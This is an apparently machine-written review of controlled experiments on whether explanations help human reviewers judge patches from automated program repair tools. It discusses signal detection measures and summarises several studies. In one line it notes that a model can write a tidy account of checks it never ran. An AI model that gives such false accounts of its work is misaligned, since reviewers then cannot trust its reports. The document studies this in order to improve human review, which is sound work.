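# Do explanations help reviewers judge machine-generated patches? The controlled experiments

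## How to tell better judgment from readier acceptance

Automated program repair is software that proposes code changes to remove a bug or a security flaw. Programmers call each proposed change a patch and usually read it as a list of removed and added lines. Most repair tools first locate the suspicious code, then generate candidate patches for it, and finally run the available tests on every candidate to discard the failures (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026, *ComPass*). Recent tools built on large language models can also start from a written bug report, edit several files and revise their patch after each test run.

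Patches that pass the tests usually go to a human reviewer, who decides whether to accept them. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023) report in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* that Meta's repair tool sends its patches to the company's ordinary code-review system, and that a software engineer checks them at Bloomberg. The reviewer often has a written explanation to read alongside the patch. The explanation might help the reviewer tell good patches from bad ones, or it might just make the reviewer more likely to accept any patch. An experiment must be specifically designed to distinguish these two effects.

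Reviewers want explanations. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed the automated checks. For refactors, which are rewrites meant to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-generated change than the human-written one, and 21 were more willing. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently.

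### Plausible patches and correct ones

A patch that passes the available tests is plausible, but it is correct only if it removes the fault and keeps the intended behaviour. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) say that a test suite samples some of the things a program must do, while correctness covers all of them.

A small example comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. An issue in Django, a web framework written in Python, asked for a change in how the software hands a database password to another program. The new code was to use an environment variable. One coding agent wrote this:

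```python
env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

Django's own fix has `str(passwd)` on the last line, because an environment variable has to be a string. The agent's patch left out this conversion but passed, because the test used only the password `'secret'`, which is already a string. It fails when the password is stored as a number. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion and passed the test. Nothing in the three lines looks odd, and a reviewer would catch the mistake only by asking what type of value `passwd` can hold.

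Such patches are common. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for a widely used benchmark and ran them on 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). Having a second AI check the patches helps only partly. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 Django patches at three effort settings. Every combination of model and setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

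### What counts as an explanation

In these experiments, an explanation is any text shown with a patch or other machine output that describes what the output does or gives reasons to think it is correct. The simplest kind is a comment, a line or two of plain language next to the code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, attached comments to assertions, which are executable statements of what must be true of a function's result. A summary describes a whole change, like a commit message, and a tool can write it once the patch exists.

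A debugging trace comes from the work that led to the patch. Kang and colleagues' tool, AutoSD, shows a hypothesis about the bug, an experiment to test it, the value that a debugger actually returned, and a conclusion. A review rationale gives reasons for a verdict on the code. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed participants an AI's recommendation to accept or reject a change, with or without reasons. If an AI also wrote the change, a participant has two machine outputs to question, the change and the recommendation.

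Any of these texts can be false. A comment can misdescribe the code, and a model can produce a tidy account of checks it never ran.

### Two rates, two measures

When experimenters already know which patches are correct, they can calculate two rates. H is the share of correct patches that reviewers accept, and F, the false acceptance rate, is the share of incorrect patches that they accept. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a reviewer who approves everything scores 100% on both.

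Signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, combines the two rates. It pictures a reviewer who forms an impression of how sound each patch looks. Correct patches look sounder on average, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reviewer says yes whenever the impression clears a threshold. An explanation could therefore do two things. It could pull the groups apart, so that correct and incorrect patches look more different, or it could lower the threshold. The theory has a measure for each:

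d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into the point on the standard bell curve with that percentage of the curve's area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is discrimination, the distance between the two groups of patches in units of their spread. When d′ is zero, reviewers accept correct and incorrect patches equally often. The measure c is acceptance bias. It is zero when the threshold for accepting a patch is midway between the groups, negative when reviewers lean towards accepting patches, and positive when they lean towards rejecting them.

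*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention for people who take advice from an AI, with H as the rate of following correct advice. Other work reverses this convention. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a "hit" is the rejection of an error, so a negative c means a tendency to reject. Shen and colleagues call F "false success", and their "false alarm" rate is 1 − H.

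If reviewers without explanations accept 70% of correct patches and 40% of incorrect ones, their d′ is about 0.78, because z(70%) is 0.524 and z(40%) is −0.253. Explanations might change these rates in different ways. In outcome A, reviewers accept 80% of correct patches and 30% of incorrect ones. In outcome B, they accept 80% of correct patches and 50% of incorrect ones.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy, half of patches correct | Accuracy, two thirds correct |
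|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 65% | 66.7% |
| Outcome A | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% | 76.7% |
| Outcome B | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 65% | 70% |

Outcome A is better judgment: d′ rises a great deal and c hardly moves. Outcome B is readier acceptance. Reviewers say yes ten percentage points more often to everything, and d′ stays almost where it was. (It creeps up from 0.78 to 0.84 because z stretches the scale towards its ends, so a step from 70% to 80% counts for slightly more than a step from 40% to 50%.)

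Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, depends on the mix of patches. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect patches, outcome B leaves accuracy at 65%, because reviewers gain as many right decisions on correct patches as they lose on incorrect ones. When two thirds of the patches are correct, as in the set Kang and colleagues gave each participant, accuracy rises from 66.7% to 70%. In a batch of 300 patches with that mix, reviewers accept 160 of the 200 correct ones instead of 140, and 50 of the 100 incorrect ones instead of 40. They make ten more right decisions overall, but they also accept ten more incorrect patches.

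The problem gets worse as the tools improve. If four fifths of plausible patches are correct, roughly the share that Yu and colleagues found, the unaided reviewers in the example are right 68% of the time, while someone who accepted every patch unread would be right 80% of the time. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging H and 1 − F, which gives correct and incorrect patches equal weight whatever their proportions. Outcome B shows no improvement on that measure.

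Accepting patches more readily is sometimes the right choice. Suppose accepting a wrong patch does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Outcome B adds ten points to both H and F, so it does more good than harm only if k is smaller than the ratio of correct to incorrect patches. That means k must be below 2 when two thirds of the patches are correct, and below 4 when four fifths are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule, in which the best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong patch leaves a security flaw open and k is above 4, outcome B does more harm than good in both cases.

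If an explanation only lowers reviewers' threshold for accepting patches, telling them that most of the patches are right could have the same effect without explaining any particular patch.

Shifts of this kind occur in people. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 participants judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Compared with people who worked unaided, those who saw an AI recommendation had a c 0.19 lower, and those who also saw an explanation and uncertainty cues had a c 0.34 lower. Neither d′ nor accuracy differed significantly between conditions. The match with outcome B is loose, because "yes" in this task meant that the theme was present, not that the AI was right. Bias can also move the other way. When Chen and colleagues used AI models as the judges, longer accounts of supposed checking made some of them more likely to reject recommendations,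 and the most affected model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%.

### The crossed design

To separate the two outcomes, an experiment needs decisions on both correct and incorrect patches, each with and without explanations. With only correct patches, outcomes A and B look identical, because H, the share of correct patches accepted, rises from 70% to 80% in both.

The result of interest is the interaction, meaning how far the effect of an explanation differs between correct and incorrect patches. In outcome A, explanations raise acceptance of correct patches by ten points and lower acceptance of incorrect ones by ten, an interaction of twenty points. In outcome B both rise by ten and the interaction is zero. A regression can express this on the z scale:

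z(chance of acceptance) = b₀ + b₁·correct + b₂·explained + b₃·(correct × explained)

Here "correct" and "explained" are each 1 or 0. The coefficient b₁ is d′ without explanations, and b₃ is the change in d′ when explanations are added, which is 0.59 in outcome A and 0.06 in outcome B.

What a published effect means depends on how the answers were scored. Kaufman and colleagues, like many experimenters, model whether each answer was right, not whether it was a yes. This swaps the roles of the main effect and the interaction. A general benefit of explanations now appears as a main effect, and a shift towards acceptance appears as an interaction between explanations and item correctness, with more right answers on correct items and fewer on incorrect ones.

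Some well-run studies can't distinguish better judgment from readier acceptance because they were designed to answer a different question. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two plausible patches for each of four vulnerabilities. The results show which patch participants preferred, but participants couldn't reject both. Gao and colleagues measured how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendation, which increases whether people follow more of its good advice or more of its bad advice.

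Another problem is that a tool that writes a wrong patch tends to explain it wrongly too, so the quality of the explanation varies with the correctness of the patch. Kaufman and colleagues dealt with this by pairing both correct and incorrect assertions with comments of each quality. Language models generated the comments, and the researchers checked and sorted them. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others were stricter, looser or partly at odds with it. An exact comment on an incorrect assertion accurately describes the mistake, which is what a reviewer would need.

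All of these measures depend on correctly labeling each patch as correct or incorrect. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, had 35 professional developers compare 189 machine patches with the original fixes. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on only 118. Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels and changed eleven, mostly because a test required a detail that wasn't in the bug report. Wrong labels make reviewers' judgment look worse than it is. If reviewers accept 70% of correct patches and 40% of incorrect ones, but one label in ten is wrong in each group, the measured rates are 67% and 43%, and d′ drops from 0.78 to 0.62.

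### Who sees what, and what else to record

In a between-subjects design, each participant works either with explanations or without them. Nothing carries over between conditions, but people differ a lot in skill and caution, which adds noise to the comparison. In a within-subjects design, every participant works under both conditions and serves as their own comparison. Because judging a patch once influences any second judgment of it, the experimenters have to rotate patches between conditions. Kang and colleagues showed each participant six patches and attached explanations to a random three. Habits picked up from the explained patches may affect how participants judge the others.

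Six patches are also too few to give one person a reliable d′. Someone who accepts all four correct patches has an H of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of decisions, which turns 4 out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Pooling decisions across people in a regression is generally safer, though the number of participants and patches still limits what an experiment can detect.

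Many experiments let people answer "unsure", and how analysts count those answers can change the result. Suppose reviewers accept 40 of 100 incorrect patches, reject 40 and are unsure about 20. F is 40% if "unsure" counts as not accepting, and 50% if the analyst drops those answers. The first method suits a workplace where nobody merges a patch they doubt. But it treats a request for more information as a rejection, and the explanation for one of Kang and colleagues' patches prompted such requests. In Le and colleagues' study, developers spent longer on the patches they marked as unknown, which suggests that "unsure" was a considered answer. Reporting the accept, reject and unsure answers separately, with and without explanations, avoids the problem.

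Confidence ratings make it possible to measure calibration, which H and F leave out. Calibration is how closely confidence tracks the chance of being right, and an explanation that raises confidence without raising accuracy makes it worse. Participants in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so a colleague couldn't use those ratings to decide which approvals to check again.

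Review time is harder to interpret, because neither a faster nor a slower review is better in itself. An explanation takes time to read but may save time spent working out what the code does. A faster decision could come from quicker understanding or from skipping the check. In the same experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123.0 seconds on average, and those who wrongly accepted one took 97.1. An explanation that moved people from the first group to the second would save about 26 seconds per review while making their judgments worse.

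## How reviewers judge machine patches that carry no explanation

An explanation can help only where reviewers make mistakes without one, and those mistakes depend on the task. People given a bug to fix and one suggested patch mostly use the patch, whether or not it is correct. Students who graded a list of candidate security patches rejected most of them, including more than half of the correct ones. An explanation that made people more willing to accept patches would therefore do harm among people fixing bugs, but might help the students.

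### Debugging with a suggested patch

Several of the older experiments tested debugging rather than review. Participants received a bug, and some also received a patch, which they could use, edit or ignore. The experimenters then judged each participant's fix. Submitting a wrong fix after seeing a wrong patch is only roughly equivalent to a false acceptance, because the participant may have rejected the patch and written an equally bad fix of their own.

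Tao, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, recruited 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to fix five real bugs in two Java projects. The patches came from GenProg and PAR, two of the earliest repair tools. For each bug, a participant saw a higher-quality patch, a lower-quality patch, or only the name of the faulty method. Of the 337 fixes they submitted, 71% were correct with the higher-quality patch, 48% with the method name and 33% with the lower-quality patch. In a regression that controlled for the bug and the type of participant, the gain from higher-quality patches was significant, but the loss from lower-quality ones was not (p = 0.09). Much of the gain came from the hardest bug, for which 70% of fixes were correct with the higher-quality patch and none were correct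 in the other two groups.

"Quality" in this experiment means how acceptable a patch looked, not whether it was correct. Tao and colleagues took the quality rankings from an earlier survey of 85 developers and students. *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the higher-ranked patch was correct for only three of the five bugs. So the 71% combines the benefit of a right answer with the benefit of a readable hint.

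Cambronero and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment, with 12 doctoral students at MIT and two bugs in C programs. For each bug, six of the students got five plausible patches, one of them correct, and the other six got only the number of the faulty line. The students with patches did not produce more correct fixes or work faster. Seven of their 12 fixes were supplied patches that they had not changed, and few of those seven were correct.

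Twelve participants are too few to establish the average effect, but the screen recordings show how they spent their time. They spent about a fifth of their time reading the patches, but only about 3% of it on patches that disabled a whole branch of the program, even though such a patch was the correct repair for one of the two bugs.

*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) reports the clearest debugging result. The 40 participants were all students, with a median of six years' programming experience. Each worked on four of nine real defects in Java projects, for about 30 minutes apiece. In one session they got no suggestion, and in the other three they got the project developers' own fix, a correct machine patch, or a plausible but incorrect one. The machine patches came from TBar, which fills in hand-written templates; SimFix, which borrows from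 similar code; and Recoder, which uses a neural network trained on past fixes. All three tools predate today's language-model agents.

Every defect had both a correct and an incorrect machine patch, so the incorrect patches were not concentrated among harder bugs. Participants didn't know where a suggestion came from or whether it was right, but the experimenters warned them that a fix could pass all the tests and still be wrong.

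| Suggestion | Correct fix | Wrong fix that passes the tests | Fix that fails the tests | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Incorrect machine patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct machine patch | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developers' own fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The rows add up to 169 sessions instead of 160. For one defect the machine patch and the developers' fix were identical, and those nine sessions count twice.)

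Eladawy and colleagues found that correct fixes fell from 15 of 40 (37.5%) to 8 of 40 (20%) when participants received an incorrect suggestion, though the drop falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.08). With correct suggestions, the share rose from 37.5% to 98%. The paper reports these changes as a 65% decrease and a 14,000% increase in debugging success, but both figures are changes in the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The 65% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for the participant and the defect.

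The rise in wrong fixes that pass the tests, from 6 to 27, is far more certain (p < 0.0001) and matters more for review. Fifteen participants gave up and submitted nothing when they had no suggestion, compared with only three when they had an incorrect one. Most of the extra wrong fixes therefore replaced missing submissions, which are much safer than wrong fixes that no test will catch.

Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often its suggestions are correct and on which outcome is counted. Going by the raw counts, the tool raises the share of correct fixes once about 23% of its suggestions are correct. But it also makes wrong fixes that pass the tests more common unless about 78% of its suggestions are correct. Between those two rates, a team would get more correct fixes and also more wrong ones that pass the tests.

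Participants had some sense that the incorrect patches were worse, rating them 6.05 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.75 for correct machine patches. One participant wrote of a "suspicion that the patch was not correct". Programming experience had no measurable effect on how well participants told good suggestions from bad ones. Incorrect patches didn't save significant time. Sessions lasted 23.5 minutes on average with an incorrect patch, 24.9 with no suggestion and 19.6 with a correct machine patch.

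After each session the participants described the bug in their own words. The description showed no real understanding of the bug in 30 of the 40 sessions with an incorrect patch, compared with 27 of the 89 sessions with a correct suggestion. Participants who hadn't understood the bug submitted the suggestion about three quarters of the time, whether it was correct (20 of 27) or not (23 of 30). An explanation might help these participants if it got them to understand the bug, but if it only reassured them, they would have even less reason to check the suggestion. Explanations could hardly have improved the results for correct machine patches, since 44 of those 45 sessions already ended in a correct fix.

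### Grading security patches

Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) came closer to ordinary review in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*. They asked 72 master's students in Amsterdam to judge patches for seven vulnerabilities in open-source Java projects. Most of the students (58%) had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, and the experimenters gave them an hour and a half of training in it beforehand. Each vulnerability came with four or five patches, 34 in all, from six general-purpose repair tools and one security tool, SeqTrans. The students knew that all the patches had passed the tests.

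Three experts had already classified the patches by consensus as 7 correct, 17 wrong and 10 partly correct. The partly correct patches closed the security hole but might break something else. In the first stage, the students saw each patch in their code editor, where nothing identified any tool as a security tool. They graded every patch as correct, partly correct or wrong, and then adopted one patch per vulnerability. Adding up the paper's counts for each patch gives the following rates.

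| Experts' verdict | Patches | Students said correct | Students said partly correct | Students said wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Partly correct | 10 | 7% | 18% | 75% |
| Wrong | 17 | 10% | 23% | 67% |

Papotti and colleagues predicted that students would recognise wrong patches more easily than correct ones. They confirmed this and concluded that code review is an effective filter. But a student who marked every patch wrong without reading it would also fit the prediction, and the real students weren't far from doing so. They called 67% of the wrong patches wrong, but also 67% of all patches. Their verdicts matched the experts' 43.3% of the time, while marking every patch wrong would have matched 50% of the time.

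(A caption in the paper gives 43.33% as the share of wrong patches that students recognised. That is almost exactly their overall rate of agreement with the experts, so the caption probably describes the wrong quantity.)

The students had some ability to discriminate. They rated correct patches as correct about twice as often as wrong patches, and three times as often as partly correct ones. If only the verdict "correct" counts as acceptance and the partly correct patches are left out, H is 22% and F is 10%. d′ is then about 0.5 and c about 1, which indicates weak discrimination and a strong bias towards rejecting. Some of that caution was appropriate, since only seven of the 34 patches were correct.

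The experts' labels may also contain errors, since raters often disagree, as the developers in Le and colleagues' study did. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), raters were unanimous on only 70.4% of 115 patches. The paper argues that people judge patches consistently only when they share written criteria. Papotti and colleagues' students had only the names of three categories and interpreted each name themselves.

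Adoption is harder to interpret, because the students had to pick something. For two of the vulnerabilities every patch on offer was wrong. Four others had at least one correct patch, and there the students adopted a correct one 51% of the time, when picking at random would have given 36%. The remaining vulnerability was an infinite loop in an image-processing library, with four partly correct patches and one wrong one. The wrong one was the most popular by far, with 45 of the 73 adoptions. (The paper's tables count 73 students, one more than its text.)

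Some of the students' comments show why a reviewer might reject a correct patch. One vulnerability had three correct patches, some of which worked by deleting code. One student rejected them because they "just remove parts of the code". Another recognized that the deleted loops served no purpose. Participants in Cambronero and colleagues' experiment had also neglected a correct patch that disabled a branch. A sentence explaining why the old code was useless might have changed the first student's mind, but a tool could attach the same sentence to a patch that deletes something important.

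### What a "security tool" label changed

In the second stage, Papotti and colleagues told the students that one of the tools specialised in security and let them change their choices. They made this claim truthfully about SeqTrans to one randomly chosen group, and falsely about a general-purpose tool to the other.

Both groups adopted more of the labelled tool's patches. The group with the false label made a higher proportion of its possible switches, but the experiment was too imprecise to establish whether the two labels worked equally well. Many of the switches did not improve the student's choice. In the group with the true label, 36 switches replaced one wrong patch with another, and 17 replaced a correct patch with a wrong one. SeqTrans had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities, so following even the true label would usually leave a student with a wrong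 patch.

Papotti and colleagues attribute this to authority bias, the habit of deferring to a supposed expert. No group reviewed the patches a second time without a label, so some reviewers may have switched simply because they reconsidered. But that wouldn't explain why they switched towards patches from whichever tool had the label. The label gave no information about any particular patch, yet it moved reviewers towards good and bad patches alike, which in signal detection terms is a change in acceptance bias.

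### Choosing between two adequate patches

Older tools gave reviewers little to read besides the code. Language models add comments to their patches, and Iannone and colleagues (November 2026) studied why people prefer one such patch to another. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals, then excluded people who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks. That left 372 choices from 93 participants, including all 14 professionals.

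For each of the four vulnerabilities, all in Java projects, participants saw a patch from GPT-4o and one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet side by side, without knowing that models had written them. All eight patches passed the tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that each fixed the vulnerability without changing the program's intended behavior. Participants rated both patches on six statements, using a five-point scale, before choosing between them. The researchers then used a regression to predict the choice from the difference in the two patches' ratings.

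| Statement | Odds ratio for each extra point |
|---|---|
| The patch preserves existing functionality | 2.64 |
| I understand how it removes the vulnerability | 2.51 |
| It removes the vulnerability | 2.05 |
| It can be applied without further changes | 1.85 |
| I understand how it changes the code's behaviour | 1.53 (not significant) |
| I understand its intention | 1.16 (not significant) |

An odds ratio of 2.51 means that if a participant rates two patches equally except that one scores a point higher on understanding the fix, the chance of choosing that patch rises from 50% to about 72%. The model also included the participant's belief that the patch works, so understanding predicted the choice beyond that belief. Knowing what a patch was trying to do added little. The professionals made only 56 choices, and none of the six ratings significantly predicted them.

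However, participants rated the patches moments before choosing one, and someone who already leaned towards one patch may have rated it higher on everything, so the ratings can't be treated as independent causes of the choice.

Participants also explained their choices in writing. Security came up in 45% of the answers and ease of understanding in 36%. Among professionals, 43% of answers mentioned ease of understanding and 27% mentioned security. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were correct because they had passed the tests. If so, that is a worrying habit in a reviewer, although it did no harm here because every patch in the experiment was sound.

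What participants reported about comments depended on how the researchers asked. At the end of the session, 76 of the 93 participants rated the influence of added comments on their decisions 4 or 5 out of 5, but only 29 of the 372 written answers mentioned more or better comments as a reason. One participant liked a patch whose comments "explain the behavior of the code better" but chose the other one, which seemed more trustworthy. In every round a majority preferred Claude's patch, although it had fewer added comments than GPT-4o's for three of the four vulnerabilities. Participants clearly weren't just picking the patch with the most comments, but comments may still matter, since there were only four pairs of patches and they differed in many other ways.

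Iannone and colleagues recommend that repair tools write comments on how a patch prevents the vulnerability, or supply a separate explanation. Their results give good reason to think people would like this, but can't show that it would improve anyone's judgment, because neither this experiment nor the one by Papotti and colleagues randomised whether a patch came with an explanation. Nobody saw the same patch with and without its comments. Participants preferred patches that seemed clear, but all eight patches were adequate, so clear comments might make bad patches more attractive too.

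### The same patches with a false author

Iannone and colleagues randomised the authorship labels on patches. After participants chose between two patches, the researchers told them that a human had written one and a language model the other, although models had written both, and let them choose again. The patch a participant had chosen got the human label in half of the cases and the model label in the rest. Other researchers had tried similar labels earlier on GenProg repairs.

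Participants switched patches in 44 of the 372 decisions. When told that a model had written the patch they chose, they switched in 32 of 186 decisions (17.2%), compared with 12 of 186 (6.5%) when told that a human had. The difference is significant (p = 0.004) and cannot be due to the code, because only the label differed. All of it came from the students, who switched 30 times under the model label and 10 times under the human one. The professionals switched twice under each, but 28 decisions per label are too few to show that experience protects people from the effect.

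This label made people less favorable toward machine patches, whereas "security tool" had made them more favorable. Both labels changed decisions by describing a patch's origin, without adding any information about the code. An explanation can accidentally have the same effect if it sounds as though an expert or a machine wrote it, so a change in acceptance after adding an explanation doesn't prove that reviewers used its content.

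The participants' accounts don't settle whether they switched because of the code or the label. For 25 of the 44 switches, the participant gave a written reason that never mentioned who had made the patch. Some of these participants may have looked again and changed their minds about the code, and others may have followed the label without saying so.

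## Early experiments with comments and documentation on machine repairs

Between 2012 and 2020, before language models could explain their own patches, three papers tested whether documentation or comments change how people handle machine repairs. All three used repairs from GenProg, and participants never had to tell correct patches from incorrect ones. The results are therefore about comprehension and trust, which are easy to mistake for the ability to judge whether a patch is correct.

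### How GenProg makes a repair

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool of the same name that starts from a faulty C program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. The tool records which statements the program executes during the failing test, since the bug is probably among them, and then makes many altered copies of the program. In each copy it may delete one of those statements, insert a statement from elsewhere in the program after it, or swap the two, but it never writes a new statement. It keeps the copies that pass the most tests, then recombines and alters them until one passes every test. Finally, it removes any changes that the tests don't require and outputs the rest as a patch.

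Copying code from elsewhere in a program can fix a bug because a program that mishandles a situation in one place often handles it correctly in another. In Le Goues and colleagues' worked example, a web server doesn't check the length declared in a visitor's request, so an attacker can send a negative length and take control of the server. Another function in the same server does check the length, and copying that check into the faulty function fixes the bug.

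A programmer who copied the check could say why it was needed, but GenProg provides no such explanation. It keeps a change because of a test score, and no step of the search identifies a cause. There are usually no partial successes to show the reviewer either. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) points out that most bugs in GenProg's main benchmark have only one failing test, so the search goes directly from passing all but one test to passing them all. The reviewer sees only the edit and the passing tests. Those results can mislead, because GenProg is prone to producing plausible but incorrect patches, a weakness that *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) calls overfitting.

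### Documentation and comprehension

Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012), in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, examined whether programmers would struggle to maintain machine-patched code. They measured maintainability by how accurately and quickly people answered questions about the code. They recruited 27 final-year undergraduates, 14 graduate students and 116 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, then excluded everyone who got fewer than 34.7% of the answers right. That left 102 of the 157 participants and about 2,100 answers.

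Each participant read 23 extracts of C code, all 50 lines long, and answered one question per extract without running the code. The questions were of five types that earlier researchers had heard developers ask during maintenance. A participant might have to give the value of a variable at a certain line, or the conditions under which the program would reach that line. The experimenters chose lines that the patched code affected and that appeared in every version of the extract, so they could ask the same question about each version. No participant saw two versions of the code for the same bug.

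Each bug had up to five versions: the original faulty code, a human patch that had lasted, a human patch that the project later withdrew, a GenProg patch, and the same GenProg patch with documentation. The documentation came from a modified version of DeltaDoc, a tool that generates descriptions of code changes. DeltaDoc traces the code symbolically to work out which conditions lead to each statement and what the statement does. It then compares its results for the code before and after the patch and writes the differences in a fixed form: when the program calls a given function, if X holds, do Y instead of Z.

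DeltaDoc normally shortens its output by dropping minor statements, conditions and function arguments. Fry and colleagues turned off most of this shortening because GenProg's patches are short and they wanted a complete description. They placed the text beside or just above the first changed line. By design, the text described what the patch did but not the reason for the change.

Documented GenProg patches were the only version on which participants answered more accurately, on average, than on the original faulty code. The differences in accuracy between versions were not significant (p = 0.066, one-sided test), but the difference in speed between the lasting human patches and the documented GenProg patches just was (p < 0.048). Compared with the original code, participants took 20.9% longer to reach a correct answer on the human patches and 10.6% less time on the documented GenProg patches.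 The paper adds these figures and reports a saving of 31.5%, but both are percentages of the time spent on the original code. Relative to the human patches, the saving is about 26%.

None of these numbers isolates the effect of documentation, because the human patches contained different code and their comments, where there were any, were the developers' own messages about the change. The fair comparison is between GenProg patches with and without documentation, which had the same code. The averages favour documentation here too, because participants were slower on the undocumented patches than on the original code. Fry and colleagues call the difference clear but report no separate significance test for it.

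They also argue that the content of the documentation mattered, because the number of comments in an extract barely helped predict whether participants answered correctly. For example, comments made up almost half the lines in a withdrawn human-written patch to Wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic, but one of them was a developer's note about work still to do. Participants answered the question about that patch correctly only 20% of the time, compared with 57.2% across all questions.

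Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.18, so confidence accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The paper doesn't report whether documentation changed the correlation.

### A clear comment on a broken patch

Fry and colleagues did not ask participants to decide whether a patch fixed the bug. They set functional correctness aside and considered patches good enough to study if they passed all the available tests. One of the paper's examples shows how much this leaves out.

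The bug was in PHP, a programming language for websites. A function that compares two pieces of text wrongly treated "abc" and "abcde" as equal. The developers fixed it by deleting three lines from that function. GenProg instead changed a different function, `php_trim`, which removes unwanted characters such as spaces from the ends of a text. Slightly simplified, the documented patch looked like this:

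```c
+ len--;   /* Do set len = len - 1 */
  if (mode & 2) {
    for (i = len - 1; i >= 0; i--) {
-     if (mask[c[i]]) {
-       len--;
-     } else
        break;
    }
  }
```

The comment is accurate, but the patch as printed breaks the function. The old loop shortened the text by one character for each unwanted character at its end, while the new code shortens every text by exactly one. A text that ends in three spaces keeps two of them, and a text with no spaces loses its last letter. Fry and colleagues nevertheless describe the two patches as functionally equivalent, because both passed the test for the bug and PHP's 8,471 other tests. Compared with the original code, participants answered questions 6.05% more accurately on the documented GenProg patch and 0.25% less accurately on the developers' patch.

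Qi and colleagues' analysis suggests how such a patch could pass thousands of tests. PHP's test script is written in PHP, and GenProg's test set-up ran it on the patched copy of PHP. A patch could therefore interfere with its own testing, and some crashes counted as passes. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without an error code and did not check the image it produced.

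Qi and colleagues checked the actual outputs and found that only 110 of 414 published GenProg patches passed the tests. Only five were correct, and those five covered two of the benchmark's 105 bugs. Fry and colleagues had taken their 18 GenProg patches from the same collection, 15 of them for PHP or libtiff. If each of the 18 was for a different bug, as the paper's counts suggest, at most two were correct.

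Qi and colleagues question the value of studying whether people understand patches when the study doesn't reveal that the patches are wrong. They also point out that 104 of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests amounted to deletions, and suggest that code with a piece missing may be easier to understand. This could explain why participants were faster on GenProg's patches than on human ones. It can't explain a difference between the same patch with and without documentation, so it doesn't undermine Fry and colleagues' evidence that documentation aids comprehension, though that evidence wasn't strong to begin with.

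Better comprehension could still help a reviewer. DeltaDoc generates its text from the code alone, so it describes a wrong patch as accurately as a correct one. A reviewer who knows that `php_trim` should remove only unwanted characters might read "set len = len - 1", see no condition attached, and reject the patch. Another reviewer might find the change easy to follow and accept it for that reason. Both reviewers would score the same on Fry and colleagues' measures.

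### Leaving the old code in view

Two later papers, by overlapping teams, measured trust. In *Trust in Automated Software Repair* (2019), Ryan, Alarcon and colleagues showed five GenProg repairs to 24 student programmers and then to 24 professionals, nearly all contractors for the US Department of Defense. The files were 7,874 to 16,779 lines long, and each repair changed 3 to 18 lines. Participants saw the old and new code side by side, with lists of the tests that passed and failed before and after the repair.

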